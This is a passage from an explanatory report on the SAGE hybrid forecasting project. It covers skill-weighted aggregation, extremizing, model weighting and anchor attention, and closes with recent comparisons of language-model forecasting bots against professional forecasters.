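Himmelstein and colleagues then tested whether predictions of people's skill could improve a crowd's forecast. They ranked people by predicted skill and combined their forecasts, using the ranks as weights. They did this on questions they had not used to predict skill, 64 in Season 1 and 98 in Season 2. Lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

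| Basis for the weights | Brier score, Season 1 | Brier score, Season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| Tests only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Simple measure | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Hierarchical measure | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| Item response measure | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| Item response measure and tests | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Every set of weights beat equal weights, improving the Brier score by 7–13% in Season 1 and 2–5% in Season 2. These effects were small, at 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations of normalized accuracy (Cohen's d) in Season 1 and 0.04 to 0.08 in Season 2. The researchers report very high statistical significance, but they counted every day of every question as a separate observation. Forecasts change little from one day to the next, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance implies.

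Weighting forecasters by skill mattered much more than the choice of skill measure. In Season 1, the hierarchical and item response measures improved on the simple one by d = 0.06 to 0.07, and in Season 2 they did not improve on it significantly. Weights based on the tests nearly matched the best weights in Season 1, even though the tests were a much poorer guide to individual skill. Averaging already cancels out many individual errors, so precise weights have less to correct. SAGE's own aggregation gave extra weight to people who had good records, made frequent small revisions, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and figures.

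The team also used what it knew about forecasters to choose which questions to show them. SAGE's recommender ranked the open questions for each forecaster, using their accuracy on similarly worded questions and the questions they and other users had chosen to answer. It moved neglected questions up the list and hid those that already had plenty of forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues compared it with a standard list ordered by closing date and popularity. After about two months, forecasters with personalized lists began to do consistently better, and their Brier scores settled about 7% lower.

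Benjamin and colleagues then simulated a stricter policy on the recorded forecasts. With all the forecasts included, the Brier score was 0.397. Dropping some of the worst performers each time a batch of questions resolved left 61% of the forecasts and improved the score to 0.376. Also capping the number of forecasts on popular questions left 38% of the original forecasts and a score of 0.375. When the team instead deleted forecasts at random until 62% remained, the score worsened to 0.402. Nearly all the gain in accuracy therefore came from dropping weak forecasters, while the cap reduced the number of forecasts without reducing accuracy. The simulation could only remove forecasts, so it couldn't test how well people would have done if the team had moved them to neglected questions.

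Later work also supports selecting skilled forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that the advantage of using superforecasters held across different forecasting systems, and recommends that managers identify small, select crowds.

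## What combining people and models gained

In Season 2, SAGE's best combined forecasts had a Brier score about 10% lower than the best from the human-only control. SAGE's individual forecasters were no more accurate on average than the control's, so the gain appeared only when the team combined individual forecasts. The statistical models contributed less to it than one might expect in a hybrid system.

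### Individual accuracy by group

Benjamin and colleagues compared the groups' standardized Brier scores on all 398 questions. Lower scores are better, and the 25th percentile is the score that the best quarter matched or beat.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 | 0.958 |
| Chart-only group (Condition B) | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 | 0.987 |
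| Model-shown group (Condition C) | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 | 1.143 |
| Adjustable-model group (Condition D) | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 | 0.989 |

No SAGE group beat the control on the mean or the median, but the charts didn't necessarily do harm. The control used a different platform, and its members made more forecasts each (148 against 134), which may have kept their forecasts more up to date.

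At the 25th percentile, the group shown a model's forecasts did best. Its lead was larger on questions with data charts, where it scored −0.618 and the control group scored −0.545. The team concludes that seeing a model's forecast helps skilled forecasters but not average ones, which fits the Season 1 finding that skilled people gave the model more weight.

That conclusion calls for some caution, because the best quarter is probably a quarter of the scores rather than a fixed set of skilled people. The standard deviations are close to 1, which is typical of scores on single questions, while people's averages over dozens of questions would vary much less. The model-shown group also had the widest spread, so showing people the model may have led to more very good forecasts and more very bad ones.

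Adjustable models added little, and people rarely used their controls. Condition D had the best mean of the three SAGE groups, but it did poorly on questions with data charts, where forecasters had a model to adjust.

### How the team combined the forecasts

SAGE had to produce a combined forecast every day for every open question, whether hundreds of people had answered it or none had. Its best entry used a four-step method.

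The system kept only the newest 40% of the human forecasts on a question and, within that group, gave older forecasts progressively less weight. It also gave more weight to people who showed signs of skill, and these weights became more unequal as the season went on and track records grew.

The third step corrected the probabilities for over- and underconfidence. Individuals tend to be overconfident, but averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious. Suppose several people each have a different piece of evidence for an event, and each gives it a 70% chance. Their evidence taken together justifies more than 70%, but the average is still 70%. Extremizing corrects this by pushing the average away from an even split. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, use a standard formula for it, which in terms of odds is:

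(a − 1)q ÷ (1 − q) = [(a − 1)p ÷ (1 − p)]ˢ

Here p is the average probability of an option, q is the corrected probability, a is the number of options and s is the strength of the correction. With two options and an s of 1.5, an average of 70% becomes 78%. An s below 1 makes the forecast less extreme, so at 0.8 the 70% becomes 66%. SAGE's best entry made combined forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and slightly more extreme by the end.

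The system added the model's forecast last. At first, the team gave the model a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight, such as a quarter. Its best entry instead gave a time-series model the weight of eight people of average skill, and the cruder models that covered some other questions the weight of four.

For example, suppose 24 average forecasters give an event a 60% chance and a time-series model gives it 90%. Leaving out the other steps, the combined forecast is (24 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.9) ÷ 32 = 0.675. If only four people have answered, it is (4 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.9) ÷ 12 = 0.8. The earlier rule would give 0.66 in both cases. Under the new rule, the model gets a quarter of the total weight in the first case and two thirds in the second, more than the 14% that Season 1 forecasters gave it. The new rule gave the model the most weight when there were few human forecasts, or when those forecasts were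 old or came from people with poor records.

### The main result and its causes

SAGE's best official entry had a Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best control entry, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation (d = 0.126). Among the experimental entries, SAGE's best score was 0.3052 and the control's was 0.3325. Both sides could file the same number of entries, so SAGE did not benefit from having more attempts.

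To find out where the difference of 0.0333 came from, the team rebuilt the winning entry in stages after the season.

| Forecasts combined with SAGE's method | Improvement on the best control entry | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasters only | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control and SAGE forecasters | 0.032 | 97% |
| Control and SAGE forecasters, plus models | 0.033 | 100% |

Nearly a third of the gain came from a better way of combining the control's own forecasts, which needed neither SAGE's forecasters nor its models. Its main improvement was to extremize less, especially early in the season.

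About two thirds of the gain came from adding SAGE's forecasters. The rules allowed SAGE to use the control's forecasts as well as its own, so its winning entry drew on 1,085 people, while the control drew on 538. SAGE's forecasters had seen charts, and many had seen model forecasts or taken the training course. The breakdown doesn't show how much of their contribution came from these aids and how much came from having twice as many people.

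Crowd size alone may not explain the improvement from adding SAGE's forecasters, which was about 0.022 in Brier score. When the team randomly deleted 38% of forecasts in its simulation of question assignment, the score worsened by only 0.005. The comparison is rough because the simulation started from a much less accurate combined forecast. SAGE's forecasters may have helped because they had different information and made different mistakes, even though they were no more accurate individually.

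Adding model forecasts at the end supplied the last 3%. This probably understates what models can contribute, because the team added them to an already very large crowd, and time-series models covered only about 45% of the questions.

On the questions for which the team's strongest model was available, combined forecasts from people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than those from people who could not. Adding the model's own forecast to the combination improved accuracy by a further 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Benjamin and colleagues call the models "key to improving accuracy", a stronger claim than these results support.

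### Why a model no better than the crowd can help

On 153 questions that all the methods covered, the ARIMA model beat a simple average of the human forecasts. So did a later model that averaged ARIMA with exponential smoothing, which predicts a series from its past values and gives recent ones more weight. Both models did slightly worse than the best combination of forecasts from the chart-only group, partly because the models made a few very bad forecasts.

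But the later model and the crowd did well on different questions, and their scores correlated at only 0.3. Suppose, for example, that two events both happen. The crowd had given the first an 80% chance and the second 40%, and the model had given the reverse. Each source scores 0.08 on one question and 0.72 on the other, an average of 0.40. Averaging the two forecasts gives 60% for both events, which improves the score to 0.32. Averaging would have gained nothing if the model had made the same mistakes as the crowd.

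The team also looked for features of questions and data that would predict which source to trust, but found no clear pattern. Near the end of the season, it trained a program to spot model forecasts that would do clearly worse than an even split. Given one such forecast and one other, the program could tell which was which about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 60% for picking out model forecasts that would beat the crowd. The team thought this might have been enough to filter out some bad forecasts had the competition continued. These results also make the forecasters' own difficulty in judging the model easier to understand, since a program with access to the whole season's results did only a little better than chance.

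Models also help when there are few forecasters. To simulate a system with many more questions per person, Benjamin and colleagues deleted random sets of forecasters and recalculated the combined forecasts with and without a model. Accuracy fell as the crowd shrank, but less when a model was included. They think the main advantage of a hybrid system is that it can cover more questions with the same number of people. However, the test used only questions that had a suitable model. An agency that doubled its list of questions would also add many about resignations or military attacks, for which SAGE's models were of little use.

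### A neural network for combining forecasts

The method above gives each person one weight at a time, whatever the question. Huang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SAGE, wanted the weight to depend on the question too, so that someone could count for more on metal prices than on elections. They adapted attention, a technique from machine translation for weighting each word in a sentence.

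In its usual form, attention compares every item in a sequence with the latest one. That makes sense for words, but the latest forecast on a question may come from anyone, and the others should not gain or lose weight by resembling it. "Anchor attention" therefore compares each forecast with the question. The program represents the question's wording as a list of numbers, a (the anchor). It makes another list, kⱼ, for each forecast j from the probabilities, the forecaster's identity and the forecast's place in the order of arrival. The weight is then:

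weight of forecast j = exp(a · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σ exp(a · kᵢ ÷ √d)

The dot product a · kⱼ is large when the two lists match well, and d is their length. The sum runs over all the forecasts so that the weights add up to 1. The program learns from resolved questions which forecasters match which questions. It treats a statistical model as one more forecaster.

The paper illustrates this with ten forecasts about Hungary's long-term interest rate. The program gives 92% of the weight to two of them, which put 60% and 70% on the correct option, and its combined forecast gives that option 63%. A plain average of the ten would give it 38%. On the competition's Brier score for ordered options, where lower is better, the combined forecast scores 0.15 and the plain average would score 0.46.

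On 375 questions from the SAGE platform, anchor attention scored 0.252 and ordinary attention scored 0.287. The best simple method, which used recency, skill weights and extremizing, scored 0.304. The main Season 2 result used a different set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the 0.3065 above.

It is unclear how well the program would have done in a live season. An earlier version of the paper describes dividing the questions into five parts and predicting each part after training on the other four. Such a test can let a program learn from questions that resolved after the one it is predicting. The later version describes retraining the program each time a question closed, as a real system would have to. But both versions report the same scores for the methods they share, so readers cannot tell which test produced them.

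The paper also compares human and machine inputs on questions that had both. When the program was given each forecaster's identity, it scored 0.297 with human forecasts alone, 0.318 with models alone and 0.290 with both. Adding models to the human forecasts improved the score by about 2%, close to the 2–3% in the Season 2 analysis. Without the forecasters' identities, adding models made no difference.

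### The team's lessons

During the season, most of the complex ways of combining forecasts did worse than the simple ones. Benjamin and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training data. Few questions had resolved in the early months, and new data sources kept arriving, so the team had to retrain its programs midway.

The team tried 28 candidate models for making the forecasts, and the simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing performed best. It clearly beat a recurrent neural network and slightly beat a method that had come second in M4, a large competition for time-series forecasting. It also needed less computation and was less likely to fail. Scores varied so much from question to question that the team needed most of the season to tell which models were good.

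Choosing a model was still easier than getting the data right, and bad data was the main cause of bad model forecasts. Some sources, including the OECD and the oil exporters' group OPEC, changed past figures when they published new ones. Faults in SAGE's own software caused errors in counts of armed conflict events. These problems were hard to find because someone had to rebuild a series by hand from its source and compare the two versions. The Iraqi oil question from Season 1, with its substitute series, was an early example.

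The team blames part of this on its own strategy. It had tried to produce model forecasts for as many questions as possible, even when the available data fitted the question poorly. These forecasts were often extreme, and more often very wrong than very right. In retrospect, the team would have covered fewer questions and spent more time checking the data. That would have conflicted with IARPA's hope that models would widen coverage. SAGE's experience suggests that a model can answer a new question with almost no extra effort, but that people still have to work to make sure the answer is sound.

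Benjamin and colleagues also point to limits they could not change. The organisers' pay scheme did more to keep people in the study than to reward accuracy, and the rules restricted what the team could add. A system with a stable set of questions and time to tune its models might do better.

### Machine forecasters since SAGE

SAGE's models were about as accurate as its crowd, but only on questions with a suitable series of numbers. Forecasting programs built on large language models can read the news and answer any kind of question, and by 2026 the best were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters.

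Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs regular tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters. The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero means the bots and professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
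| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the two 2026 seasons was too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reaches a similar conclusion on a different set of questions, although its human forecasts date from 2024. The professionals were still stronger as individuals. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

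Choosing which bots to combine matters, much as choosing forecasters did for SAGE. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse.

Better machines also change what people can gain from advice. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters an assistant to consult while working on six questions. The assistant was based on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023. One version was designed to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The assistants improved the accuracy of the 991 participants. Participants could question them and ask for reasons, which SAGE's forecasters could not do with a line on a chart.

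Showing one source's forecast to the other may still be less effective than averaging the two. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) reversed SAGE's arrangement and gave two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the human crowd's median forecast. This improved the models' accuracy by 17–28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. How much averaging adds with today's stronger models depends on whether their errors still differ from people's. That is less certain than it was for ARIMA, because language models draw on much of the same news as the forecasters they would be helping. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a review of the field, lists how to handle such correlated forecasts among the field's main unsolved problems.
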